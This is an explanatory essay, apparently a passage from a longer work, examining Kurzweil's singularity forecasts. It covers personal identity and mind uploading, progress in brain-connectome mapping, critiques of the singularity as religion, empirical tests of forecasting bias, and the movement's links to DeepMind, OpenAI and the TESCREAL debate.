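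The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles made a related charge in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999). She began with Moravec's scenario, in which a robot surgeon reads a brain layer by layer and transfers the mind to a computer. She asked how an intelligent man could believe that a mind can be separate from its body. She traced the belief to the 1940s, when engineers learned to measure information without considering its meaning or the material that carried it. This helped them design telephone lines, but people then began to talk as if information could exist without any material.

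Kurzweil can fairly reply that his patterns always need some material, just not a particular one. A song can move from a vinyl record to a phone, and saying so doesn't commit anyone to believing in anything immaterial. This answers Hayles better than it answers Searle, who thinks a mind may be more like digestion, which needs the right chemistry. Kurzweil's line about people becoming software also invited the charge. Dembski's 1999 essay explains that this idea is attractive because hardware breaks, while software, considered as pure mathematics, can't be destroyed. However, a program that no machine is running doesn't think.

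### What the forecast needs

The question of whether minds are wholly physical is easy to confuse with the question of whether the right program or organisation is enough to produce one. Philosophers have given every combination of answers to the two.

| | The right organisation is enough | It isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| **Minds are wholly physical** | Dennett, Minsky | Searle |
| **Minds aren't wholly physical** | Chalmers | Dembski |

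Whether Kurzweil is right about materialism doesn't settle whether he is right about conscious machines. Chalmers rejects materialism because of the zombie argument, but he concludes from his argument about replacing neurons that a silicon system with the right organisation would be conscious. According to Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness*, Chalmers in 2023 put the chance of conscious AI within a decade at about 25 per cent. Searle is sure that minds are physical and equally sure that running a program isn't enough to produce one.

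His forecasts about intelligence need even less. When Chalmers writes about a singularity, he means an intelligence explosion, and zombies could bring one about.

A nonphysical mind would threaten the forecasts only if it changed what people do. Descartes thought the soul moved the body through a small gland in the brain. If he was right, some neurons would fire without a physical cause, and a simulation of the physical brain would go wrong at those points. Neuroscientists haven't found any such neurons, though they haven't checked every one. Chalmers's view doesn't need this kind of influence, but Dembski's reader seems to, because a reader who never affected the text could never make a person talk about having a mind.

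Even if a soul moves the body, that wouldn't rule out thinking machines. In 1950 Turing considered the objection that God gives souls to people but not to machines, and replied that this restricts what an almighty God can do. If God chose to give a machine a soul, Turing wrote, its builders would, like parents, provide a home for the soul but not create it.

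## Would a copy of your mind be you?

For someone to live on in a computer, the program there must be conscious and must also be that person, not someone else with the same memories. Kurzweil's answer is patternism, his view that a person is a lasting pattern of matter and energy. The main difficulty with this view, which he has described as clearly as any of his critics, is that a pattern can be copied.

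### Water round the rocks

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil compares himself to the shape that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The shape can last for years, although the water changes every moment. Our bodies likewise keep replacing their atoms with new ones from food, water and air. According to his 2005 book, the brain's microtubules, the protein filaments that give a neuron its structure, have a half-life of about ten minutes, and one type of receptor at the synapses lasts about five days. He concludes that he is made of completely different matter than he was a month ago, so he can't be the matter itself.

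"Completely" is an exaggeration. Nuclear tests in the 1950s and 1960s put extra radioactive carbon into the air, which later let researchers date the DNA in people's brain cells. They found that the DNA in neurons of the cerebral cortex was about as old as the person. But hardly anyone would say that a few old carbon atoms make them who they are, so this barely weakens Kurzweil's argument.

The argument shows that a person can outlast the particular matter they are made of. For uploading, Kurzweil must also claim that having the same pattern is enough to be the same person, and the stream analogy doesn't support that. If an engineer arranged rocks in another valley so that the water there made exactly the same shape, there would be two streams.

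### Ray and Ray 2

Kurzweil raises the problem himself in a thought experiment. Nanobots scan his brain while he sleeps, and a computer runs a copy of his mind. The new Ray remembers growing up in Queens and going to MIT, and is delighted that the technology works. In the morning, someone tells the old Ray that the copy was a success and that his old brain is no longer needed. Kurzweil writes that he might then see the flaw in identifying himself with a pattern. The copy can't be him, because he is still there and might never have known that the copy existed.

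Now suppose that surgeons replace a small part of his brain with an electronic equivalent, then another part, and so on until none of the original remains. After each operation he feels like himself, and his friends agree that he is. There is never a second Ray. Yet the process leaves one electronic Ray and no biological one, just as copying his brain and destroying the original would. If the copy isn't Ray, gradual replacement seems to have killed him too, even though nobody noticed.

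Kurzweil has changed his mind about this. In the 2001 essay, he presented the puzzle as a sign of how hard the subject is. In Edge's *WHAT IS YOUR QUESTION* (2002), he called the two procedures "entirely equivalent". In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he concluded that gradual replacement would be the end of him, then asked whether ordinary life is constantly replacing him with someone else. He didn't answer, and said only that he remained a patternist despite these dilemmas. In *celebrating* (2020), a selection of essays for the book's fifteenth anniversary, he reprinted the argument with its conclusion that gradual replacement "also means the end of me".

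In *This is your brain on neural implants* (2012), an excerpt from *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil calls a copy of your mind "You 2". He holds that You 2 is conscious and starts out with all your patterns, but is a different person, because you still exist and the two of you immediately begin to have different experiences. If your brain is instead replaced gradually, he thinks you are still you, even though the result is equivalent to You 2. He argues that the body naturally replaces its own parts, and nobody thinks this destroys the person. According to Faruque, Kurzweil's 2024 book explains the difference by continuity, since gradual replacement never produces an original and a copy that exist side by side.

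This answer is reasonable, because two things can be exactly alike and have different histories, like a genuine banknote and a perfect forgery. But it changes the theory. If You 2 has your whole pattern and still isn't you, then a person must be a pattern with the right history. Kurzweil's answer therefore requires a machine's past to matter to what it is now, which Dembski had argued is impossible.

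It also undermines his 1999 promise of immortality. As Faruque summarises *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, people will live forever by frequently backing up their "mind files", and anyone who neglects this may have to go back to an earlier version of themselves. On Kurzweil's later view, restoring the file after a fatal accident would create a You 2. In his 2005 book, he accepts a similar conclusion about cryonics, the practice of freezing people who have just died in the hope that future doctors can revive them. If the doctors had to rebuild the brain from new materials, he writes, the person who woke up would be someone else.

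Continuity also has a problem, which Hobbes noticed in the seventeenth century. In his example, sailors replace a ship's planks one at a time, while somebody keeps the old planks and builds a ship from them. Suppose a hospital kept the neurons it removed and put them back together as a working brain. That brain would have a good claim to be the patient, and the electronic one would seem more like a copy, as You 2 was. So whether Kurzweil's patient survives seems to depend on whether the hospital throws the old neurons away.

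### What happens to Nora?

Philosophers have several answers to Kurzweil's puzzle, and one case shows where they differ. On Sunday night, nanobots scan the brain of Nora, who has a failing heart, without harming it. By Monday morning, a working copy of it controls an artificial body. Nora and the copy both remember going to bed on Sunday. Nora's heart stops at noon on Monday.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), argued that a death like Nora's is about as good as ordinary survival. What matters, he thought, is psychological continuity, the overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that link a person to her later self. He called this relation R and held that any reliable cause of it would do, including a scanner. His main argument asks what would happen if a brain were divisible:

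1. People can survive with only half of the upper brain. If surgeons moved one half of Nora's brain into a new body and destroyed the other half, she would survive.
2. Suppose they move each half into a different body, and both operations succeed. Each of the two women who wake up has the same link to Nora as the survivor in the first case.
3. Nora can't be both of them, since they are two people, and nothing makes one a better candidate than the other. Strictly speaking, then, she is neither.
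4. But this can't be as bad as death. Her link to each woman is just as good as before, and all that has changed is that the other operation also worked.
5. So people who want to survive should care about the link and not about identity.

Parfit put the difference in a formula:

personal identity = R + U

U stands for uniqueness, meaning that only one later person has relation R to the earlier one. In Nora's case U is missing, because the woman in bed and the copy both continue from the Nora of Sunday night. Parfit thought that U matters very little.

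One might object that the copy doesn't continue from the Nora who dies at noon on Monday, since it has no memory of her morning. Parfit compared this to taking a sleeping pill that makes people forget the last half hour before they fall asleep. Someone who has taken it knows as she lies in bed that she won't remember these thoughts tomorrow, but she doesn't think she is about to die. The comparison is good, though most people would say that the person who took the pill expects to wake up herself, while Nora can't expect to experience the copy's afternoon. Parfit replied that this expectation assumes some deep extra fact about who will have an experience, beyond the physical and psychological links, and that there is no such fact.

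Parfit offers the best defence of uploading, and it would make Kurzweil's backups worth having again, but Kurzweil doesn't use it. He instead sympathises with the person who refuses to have their old body disposed of, and Parfit would say that this person is making a mistake.

Susan Schneider, an American philosopher, thinks that Nora dies. In *Artificial You* (2019), she argued that patternism can't be right as it stands, because a person, unlike a pattern, can't be in two places at once. If the woman in bed and the copy were both Nora, they would be the same person. But they are in different rooms, and one has chest pains while the other feels fine.

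On this view, destroying the original doesn't make the copy Nora. If the copy isn't Nora while she is alive, it can't become her just because her heart fails at noon in another room. So a scan that killed her on Sunday night wouldn't preserve her either. Schneider suggests that a patternist should at least require a person to follow a continuous path through space and time, as ordinary objects do, and uploading by scanning breaks that path.

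A patternist could reply that Nora, like a novel, survives as long as one copy does. But a novel has no experiences. If Nora were like a novel, she would be both in pain and free of pain at eleven o'clock, and it would be hard to explain why the woman in bed should be comforted. Schneider's argument refutes the claim that the pattern is enough, which Kurzweil gave up when he said that You 2 isn't you. It doesn't refute the claim that a person survives gradual replacement, because in that case the patient's brain never leaves her head.

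Chalmers cautiously defended gradual replacement in 2010. He thought it natural to say that a copy like Nora's is somebody else, and he took seriously the argument that destructive scanning is therefore a form of death. But he countered with a case in which surgeons replace 1 per cent of a brain each month for 100 months, and consciousness continues throughout, as his argument about Joe suggests it would. The patient seems to survive the first month, and if she survives each later month too, she survives them all. He didn't claim to know which kinds of uploading people would survive, but he said he would be happy to upload himself if he could do it gradually.

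Many small steps can still add up to a large change, just as removing grains one at a time eventually leaves no heap. The speed of replacement raises another problem. If a patient can survive the procedure over 100 months, she can presumably survive it over 100 hours, and it is hard to see why 100 seconds would kill her. At the fastest possible speed, surgeons would replace the whole brain at once, which looks like destroying it and putting a copy in its place. Supporters of gradual uploading have to either say at what speed the patient would no longer survive or accept that destructive scanning is survivable too.

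Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher at the City University of New York, rejects the premise that the copy has a mind, which is granted for the sake of argument in the other answers. In a comment below his blog post *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, he said that supporters of uploading had done nowhere near enough work in philosophy or cognitive science to show that it is possible, though he didn't call it impossible in principle. Like Searle, he distinguished simulating something from having the thing itself, using photosynthesis as his example. In a 2014 reply to Chalmers, he argued that uploading presupposes that the mind is a computation, which is what its supporters need to prove. On this view, nobody has given Nora a good reason to think that the machine in the next room has a mind.

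Joho the Blog's *Kurzweil on Self* similarly objects that democracy emerges from free individuals, and that the same pattern written on paper isn't a democracy. Kurzweil can reply that his pattern would be running, not just written down, but Searle and Chalmers couldn't settle whether a running program would be conscious.

One of Pigliucci's readers asked him to imagine that trustworthy aliens invite him to visit their spaceship. To get him there, they would have to copy him, kill him painlessly and reassemble him on board from different atoms of the same kinds. The reader asked what exactly, if anything, is troubling about this. The puzzle is useful because the copy is flesh and blood, so objections about simulation or silicon don't apply. People who would still refuse must think, like Schneider, that even a perfect and conscious copy is someone else.

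### A mind a million times larger

Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines before many upload, and the merger raises a different problem for patternism. The pattern in the stream still counts as the same pattern because it changes slowly. If the cloud multiplies people's computing power by millions, as Kurzweil expects, the original pattern will be a millionth of the whole or less.

Kurzweil can point out that children become adults without dying, although adults remember almost nothing from before the age of three. He also describes himself as a pattern that can influence how it evolves, so he would be choosing the changes. The comparison with childhood is limited, because a three-year-old's brain is already most of its adult size. Much would depend on whether the old memories and aims still guided the enlarged mind or were just stored in a small part of it. On Parfit's view, psychological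 connections come in degrees, so there may be an answer to how much of the person of 2030 remains in the mind of 2045, but no yes-or-no answer to whether they are the same person.

### How much of a brain has anyone mapped?

Uploading also requires a complete record of someone's brain. To map the connections between neurons, researchers usually take a dead brain or a piece of one, harden it with chemicals, cut it into extremely thin slices, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and follows each nerve fibre from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

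In October 2024, an international team published the complete map of an adult female fruit fly's brain, made from slices about 40 nanometres thick, roughly a two-thousandth of the width of a human hair. Six months later, the MICrONS project published a map of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, along with recordings of how tens of thousands of its neurons responded while the mouse watched films.

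| Map | Year | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, whole nervous system | 1986 | 302 | About 7,000 |
| Fruit-fly larva, whole brain | 2023 | 3,016 | 548,000 |
| Human cortex, 1 cubic millimetre | 2024 | About 16,000 | About 150 million |
| Adult fruit fly, whole brain | 2024 | 139,255 | More than 50 million |
| Mouse cortex, 1 cubic millimetre | 2025 | About 84,000 | 523 million |
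| *Whole human brain, for comparison* | | *86 billion* | *About 100 trillion* |

Late in 2025, another team released a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, with about 166,000 neurons. The map includes the nerve cord, which controls the legs and wings.

A human brain has over 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's. Correcting the fly map took about 33 person-years, so at the same rate per neuron a human brain would take 20 million person-years. Better software will cut this enormously, as it must for mapping a human brain to be feasible. Storage is also a problem. In 2001 Kurzweil estimated that a full record of his brain would take thousands of trillions of bytes. The images of that single cubic millimetre of human cortex took 1.4 thousand trillion bytes, and a brain is more than a million times larger. The comparison is a little unfair to him because a finished map takes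 far less space than the images behind it, but researchers would still have to collect the images first.

### What the wiring leaves out

A wiring map, which shows how neurons connect, can reveal a good deal by itself. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a computer model of most of the fly's brain. They gave every neuron the same simple rule and estimated the strength of each connection from the number of synapses. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which neurons would make a fly stick out its proboscis to feed.

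But the model treats neurons as much more alike than they are. An electron microscope shows how big a synapse is, which is only a rough guide to its strength. It doesn't show most of the chemistry that determines how a neuron responds. Eve Marder, a neuroscientist at Brandeis University, has spent decades studying about 30 neurons that control a crab's stomach. She found that the same circuit produces different rhythms depending on which chemicals reach it. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated a roundworm's neurons one at a time and watched the others respond. The signals often travelled differently than expected from the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act on distant cells.

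Most maps also show little about what glia do. These are the brain's non-neuronal cells, and they outnumbered neurons two to one in the human sample. Biologists long thought that glia mainly supported neurons, but in young zebrafish some glia track failed attempts to swim and eventually make the fish give up. The map covers only the brain, so an upload would also need a model of the body.

Researchers can fill some of these gaps by inference. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues trained a network wired like the fly's visual system to detect motion. Training set the unknown connection strengths, and the result matched measurements from 26 earlier studies. This is encouraging for research on how flies see, but less so for uploading. Training finds strengths that perform the task, whereas an upload needs the ones a particular person had, because her memories probably depend on them. A simulation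 with connection strengths typical of humans might be a good mind without being Nora's.

### The forecast for the 2020s

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that by the third decade of the century, which ends in 2030, we would be able to completely map "all relevant features" of every neuron and synapse in the human brain and recreate them in computers. In another essay from the same period, which he reprinted in 2020, he predicted a complete map within 30 years, "possibly much sooner". So far researchers have mapped the wiring of about a millionth of a human brain, without most of the other features he listed.

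Kurzweil underestimated how fine the scans would have to be. He cited a plan to scan a mouse's nervous system at a resolution of just under 200 nanometres, which he thought was very close to good enough. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, and the fly map needed images with 4-nanometre pixels. A newer method may prove him partly right. Researchers in Austria and at Google showed in 2025 that they could swell mouse brain tissue to 16 times its length in a gel and then trace its connections with a light microscope. The method can also show where particular molecules are, which electron microscopes mostly can't.

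How late Kurzweil will be depends on the rate of progress. The number of neurons mapped must double about 19 times to get from a fly's brain to a human one. At his usual rate of one doubling a year, a human map would be finished in about 2043. But between the worm in 1986 and the fly in 2024, the size of the largest complete map doubled only about every four years, and at that rate a human map would be finished early in the next century. Two maps give only a very rough trend, and progress has been much faster recently.

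Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues published a survey of 312 neuroscientists in 2025. Most respondents agreed that long-term memories are stored mainly in the brain's physical structure, which supports Kurzweil's idea that a good enough scan could capture them. Their median estimate for the first emulation of a human brain was about 2125. Making it would probably involve slicing a brain and scanning the slices. A scan that leaves the original alive, as in Nora's case, needs the nanobots that Kurzweil expected by 2030. So does replacing a living brain bit by bit, which is the only route he thinks a person would survive.

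## Is the singularity a forecast or a faith?

Kurzweil was born in 1948 and hopes to live until the nanobots arrive. He has taken as many as 250 dietary supplements a day to improve his chances, and he has kept his late father's letters and papers so that an AI can one day re-create him. Eternal life and the return of the dead are usually religious promises, and several scholars and journalists think the Singularity is a religion.

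### The apocalyptic pattern

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has made the most detailed comparison of the popular books of Kurzweil and Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010). These ancient writings, such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation, foretell that God will soon end the present world and make a better one.

| | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
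|---|---|---|
| **What is wrong now** | Evil forces make good people suffer | Bodies limit what people can learn, and then die |
| **The coming break** | God will soon defeat evil, as he has always planned | Evolution will soon produce superhuman machines, inevitably |
| **New bodies** | Glorified, like those of angels | Robotic, and later virtual |
| **Eternal life** | The dead rise to live in God's kingdom | Minds live on as software, and computers re-create the dead |

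Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, add that the robot apocalypse follows a similar order to some Christian accounts. In those accounts, Jesus reigns on earth for a thousand years before God destroys it and creates a new Jerusalem. In the robot version, technology first makes life on earth a paradise, and machine life later replaces biological life.

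Geraci looks at Japan to show that the pattern comes from the West's religious background. In the early days of industrial robotics, Shinto priests performed rituals when new robots arrived in Japanese factories, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. Robots there could be sacred without being seen as a way to escape the body. An essay in The Kenyon Review similarly argues that the hope for an individual's personality to survive death is very biblical, whereas Hindu and Buddhist traditions treat personality as something that doesn't last. One country is a small sample, but the comparison makes it quite likely that Western religion influenced what Western futurists hope for.

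Kurzweil has also invited the comparison with religion. Geraci notes that Kurzweil called his project a "spiritual quest" and wrote about the need for a new religion. At the end of the documentary *Transcendent Man*, Kurzweil considers whether God exists and answers, "Not yet."

Still, the parallel fits Moravec better than Kurzweil. Geraci says these writers value the mind and see the body as a hindrance, but Kurzweil thinks a mind without a body would soon be depressed. Geraci also says both men consider a replica as good as the original, but Kurzweil has denied this since at least 2005. The table also omits judgment, which is central to Revelation. There, God separates the saved from the damned, while Kurzweil expects superior minds to look after everybody, including people who refuse to merge with machines.

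### Rapture for nerds

Geraci credits these writers with being open about their spiritual aims and doesn't mean "religious" as an insult, but the science journalist John Horgan does. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Consciousness Conundrum* (2008), Horgan admitted that at 54, with grey hair and a bad knee, he would love to believe in the singularity. He concluded that it was "a religious rather than a scientific vision" (quoted in IEET's *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?*) and called such hopes pseudoscientific. His main evidence was that nobody had worked out the neural code, the rules by which the brain's signals represent thoughts and memories.

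Horgan later turned to medicine in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, pointing out that the first draft of the human genome had produced few treatments ten years after scientists announced it. Drugs aimed at particular cancers had disappointed, and the search for Alzheimer's drugs had mostly failed. Like Allen and Greaves, he thought biologists kept finding new layers of complexity. Horgan suspected Kurzweil of repeating a sales pitch for his books, lectures and food supplements. He called the 2008 Singularity Summit, where he had debated Kurzweil, "a revival meeting for the faithful".

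Slow progress in medicine is good evidence that Kurzweil was wrong about the timing, but it undermines the charge of pseudoscience, because it can count against his claims only if they are testable. The progress so far fits a forecast that was much too optimistic. Doctors can now cure some patients of sickle-cell disease by editing their genes, and two recent drugs modestly slow Alzheimer's.

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot compared the Singularity with religious doctrine in 2012, drawing on theologians such as Maimonides and Luther. She used terror management theory to explain its appeal. According to this psychological theory, people hold more tightly to comforting beliefs when reminded of death. She added that this doesn't show the Singularity is false, any more than it shows that God doesn't exist.

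In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, extended the criticism to Silicon Valley's billionaires. He argued that they believe technology can solve every problem, and that this belief justifies endless growth for their companies while promising an escape from death. He gave physical evidence against their predictions, such as that transistors can't keep shrinking once they are a few atoms wide and that Mars is a terrible place to live. The rest of his evidence concerns who profits from the belief, which helps to explain why rich people like the predictions but doesn't show whether they are true.

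### What would make it a forecast?

Kurzweil replies that his conclusions come from data. He wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* that he had only been trying to time his inventions, not looking for a substitute for religion. Many members of the wider transhumanist movement, which aims to overcome human limits through technology, see themselves as heirs of the Enlightenment, according to the Guardian essay *God in the Machine*.

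A resemblance to religion can't refute a prediction. People prayed for the sick to be healed for thousands of years before penicillin made it possible to cure many infections. Geraci largely accepts this. In *Engineering Prophecies* (2018), he called trend data "more promising" than a vision in the night, because anyone can measure technological progress, but he objected that extrapolation can't allow for surprises or economic limits. He also observed that no apocalyptic vision has ever come true. That would be a strong argument if Kurzweil's predictions clearly belonged with apocalyptic visions, but one could just as easily group them with Moore's law, which held for decades.

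A better way to tell a forecast from a faith is to look at how its author handles it. Someone making a forecast gives a date and a measure, and revises it if it fails. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) treat Kurzweil's claim that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 as a model of a forecast that can be checked as stated. By contrast, when another researcher predicted an "Omega point" around 2040, readers had to study his paper to learn what would count as one.

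Kurzweil's other claims vary a good deal:

| Claim | Date | Agreed measure? | What he did after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | Every year | Mostly | Described a slower trend but kept 2045 |
| A machine passes the Turing test | 2029 | Yes, in the bet | Not due yet |
| Medicine adds a year of life per year | 2011 | Yes | Moved the date to 2029 |
| The Singularity | 2045 | No | Not due yet |
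| Machines are conscious | None | No, and he thinks there can't be one | Nothing can count as a miss |
| The universe wakes up | No firm date | No | Nothing can count as a miss |

The top half of the table consists of forecasts, some of them bad. The last two rows are closer to faith, though Kurzweil openly calls his view of machine consciousness philosophical. The Singularity is in between, because it has a date but no test that would settle whether it had happened.

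Kurzweil's response to the price data is the part of his case that looks most like faith. The curve behind his 2045 date turned out to be too steep, but he kept the date while using a much lower estimate of what a human mind needs. Scientists sometimes rescue a theory this way too. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory of gravity and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. This was respectable because it led to a new prediction that could have failed, and in 1846 they found Neptune.

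Kurzweil's defense also implies a forecast. If a trillion calculations per second are enough for a human mind, then a program as capable as a person should run at that speed. The early evidence isn't encouraging, since GPT-3 needed about 3.5 trillion calculations per second to produce ten word fragments a second, and it was far less capable than a person. But much smaller models have since outperformed GPT-3, so Kurzweil could still be right.

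Geraci's table also includes inevitability. Here too a forecast differs from a prophecy, because it depends on conditions. Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing a trend by asking whether it would have survived if history had gone a little differently. They found that Moore's law seemed to depend mainly on a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes. Kurzweil could add conditions like these to his law and lose nothing as a forecaster, but he would have to stop calling the sixth epoch the destiny of the universe.

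### Saved just in time

If fear of death drives belief in the singularity, forecasters might predict that it will arrive in time to save them. Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, noticed this pattern among colleagues who hoped to upload their minds. For a talk in 1993, she collected public predictions of when uploading would be possible and compared each date with the year the forecaster would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the two matched every time.

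Maes didn't keep her data. Kevin Kelly, the critic of "thinkism", repeated the exercise with predictions of the Singularity in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), which he named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. He proposed as a law that most favourable predictions about future technology are for dates within the forecaster's lifetime.

His own evidence was weak. Only about half of the predictions fell within the forecaster's lifetime, even though he assumed that everyone would live to 100. A young forecaster would also satisfy the law without wishful thinking, because a 30-year-old can expect to live to see almost any date in the next fifty years.

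Armstrong and Sotala tested the more striking version of the claim, that forecasters predict salvation will arrive just before their own deaths. They collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of them. Only 12 of the 55 (22 per cent) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, before or after. Dates spread evenly over fifty years would produce the same result, since the year of death and the five years on either side make up 22 per cent of that period.

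AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports another test on a later version of the data. If people predicted AI for the end of their own lives, older forecasters would expect it much sooner than younger ones, and the correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted waiting time would be close to −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, so age explained about 0.03 per cent of the variation in predicted waiting times.

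Both tests concern human-level AI, which wouldn't by itself save anybody. AI Impacts notes that the law might still hold for uploading or the Singularity, where the forecaster has more to gain. Nobody seems to have tested this with data that others can check.

Kurzweil's own dates only partly fit the pattern. In 1999 he forecast human-level AI for 2029, and an American man of his age could then expect to live until about 2026, so that forecast fits. His 2005 forecast of the Singularity for 2045 doesn't, because the same kind of estimate gave him until about 2028. He would be 97 in 2045, and he needs medicine to keep him alive until then. He now expects that by 2029 medicine will start adding a year of life for every year that passes, which is suspiciously just when he would need it. But his formula would have let him put the Singularity in the early 2030s, and someone choosing a date to save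 himself would have been tempted to do so.

Armstrong and Sotala did find a different pattern. Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36 per cent) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. A prediction in that range makes the forecaster's work sound important, but the forecaster may have retired by the time anyone can check it.

They also mistakenly reported that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. It recorded how people had reached their predictions, not whether they were experts, and Kurzweil appeared in both groups. When Armstrong sorted the forecasters correctly, 54 per cent of people working specifically on human-level AI expected it in 10 to 25 years, compared with 27 per cent of other AI researchers. This difference doesn't have to be wishful thinking, because people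 who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to work on it. The mistake doesn't affect the test of expected lifetimes, which didn't use that column.

Kurzweil has kept the same date for human-level AI, which was thirty years away when he first gave it and is now about three. Whatever other faults his forecast has, it has not kept human-level AI always about twenty years away.

### From the summits to the laboratories

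In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then twenty, wrote a set of principles for "singularitarians" and helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He wanted to bring about the singularity as soon as possible, but within a year he began to worry that a very intelligent machine might not be kind. In 2006 the institute, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel helped organise the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford. The summits ran almost every year until 2012.

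Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University in 2008. It opened the next year at a NASA research centre in California, with money from Google. Geraci reports that more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first nine-week programme. The university doesn't grant degrees. It also sold executives short courses that, according to Horgan, cost up to $25,000.

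Geraci found signs of influence elsewhere too. In a survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30 per cent had read at least one book of this kind, though people who answer such surveys may be unusually keen readers. A 2007 report on nanotechnology by a committee of the US Congress cited Kurzweil and discussed the Singularity. But when Geraci visited the robotics institute where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed these ideas before.

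The summits had their greatest effect through DeepMind, the London company that later built AlphaFold. Shane Legg, one of its founders, has said that reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* helped convince him that computing power and data would keep growing exponentially, and he began to expect human-level AI by about 2028. He and his co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke at the 2010 summit and used it to meet Thiel, whose fund became one of DeepMind's first investors. Google bought the company in 2014. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI the following year, partly because they didn't want Google to control the technology. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky, who by then wanted AI development to stop, had got many people interested in human-level AI and had helped DeepMind raise money.

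Google hired Kurzweil as a director of engineering in December 2012. In 2018, Geraci noted in *Engineering Prophecies* that Kurzweil's team was working on suggested replies to emails, and he thought the leap from this to godlike machines was much bigger than enthusiasts admitted. Less than five years later, systems that predict text were holding conversations about almost anything. They weren't godlike, but they were closer to it than he had expected.

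This history complicates Kurzweil's claim to have discovered a law. If his book helped persuade Legg to start a laboratory, and that laboratory set off a race, then the forecast helped bring about what it predicted. That makes the outcome look less inevitable, though it doesn't make the forecast less accurate. Moore's law also helped bring about what it predicted, because chip companies used it for years as a shared schedule.

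### Near the singularity, unclear which side

In January 2025 Altman posted a six-word story: "near the singularity; unclear which side." That June, in his essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that humanity was past the event horizon and the take-off had started. In January 2026 Musk, who runs xAI, announced that we had entered the Singularity.

They use the word much more loosely than Kurzweil does. Altman's singularity is gentle because people quickly get used to each new wonder, and in the 2030s they still love their families and swim in lakes. A claim that the singularity has already started is harder to test than a claim that it will happen in 2045, because it gives no date by which it could be proved wrong. But in his essay Altman also expected systems that could produce new insights to arrive in 2026, and robots that could do real-world tasks to arrive in 2027. The first forecast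 looks right, given the mathematical results of 2026.

Some critics think this talk repeats the old religious message. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, applies Geraci's reading to the present industry, which tells people that technology will fix a broken world and an imperfect body. Religion News Service's *Building God, Fearing Doom* points out that people who expect AI to end civilisation also use religious language. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar complaint in an October 2024 essay. He wrote that describing practical technological goals in religious terms was dangerous, and that he disliked hearing people talk like prophets leading others to salvation.

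The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think the problem goes beyond language. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they argued that seven overlapping ideologies drive the race to build human-level AI. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres traced these ideologies to the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century, which tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They cited the biologist Julian Huxley as one link, since he popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society soon afterwards. They also pointed out that several of the movements share people and donors, and argued that the promise of utopia distracts from harm that AI companies already do, such as exploiting workers.

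The historical link to eugenics is real, but it doesn't prove the ideas wrong. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who created much of modern statistics, were all eugenicists, and statisticians still use correlation coefficients. A critic would have to show that a particular idea still depends on eugenic beliefs. Kurzweil values intelligence above almost everything else, but he expects enhancements to become cheap enough for everyone and doesn't want to stop anybody from having children.

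The seven labels also cover people who want opposite things. Kurzweil wants to continue toward the singularity he predicts for 2045, while Yudkowsky published a book in 2025 arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone and that governments should ban it. Gebru and Torres can answer that both men have told the public for decades that superhuman AI is possible and matters more than anything else, and that this message attracted money and talent regardless of what either man advised. DeepMind's history supports them on that point.

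Gebru and Torres's best argument is about safety testing and doesn't depend on history. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what it has to carry. A system meant to do anything a person can do has no such specification, so nobody can list the conditions it has to meet before it is safe to use. Gebru and Torres conclude that companies should instead build systems for well-defined purposes. Kurzweil could reply that people learn to trust human doctors and pilots without a complete specification of a human being. But examiners have long experience of how people fail and much less of how machines do.
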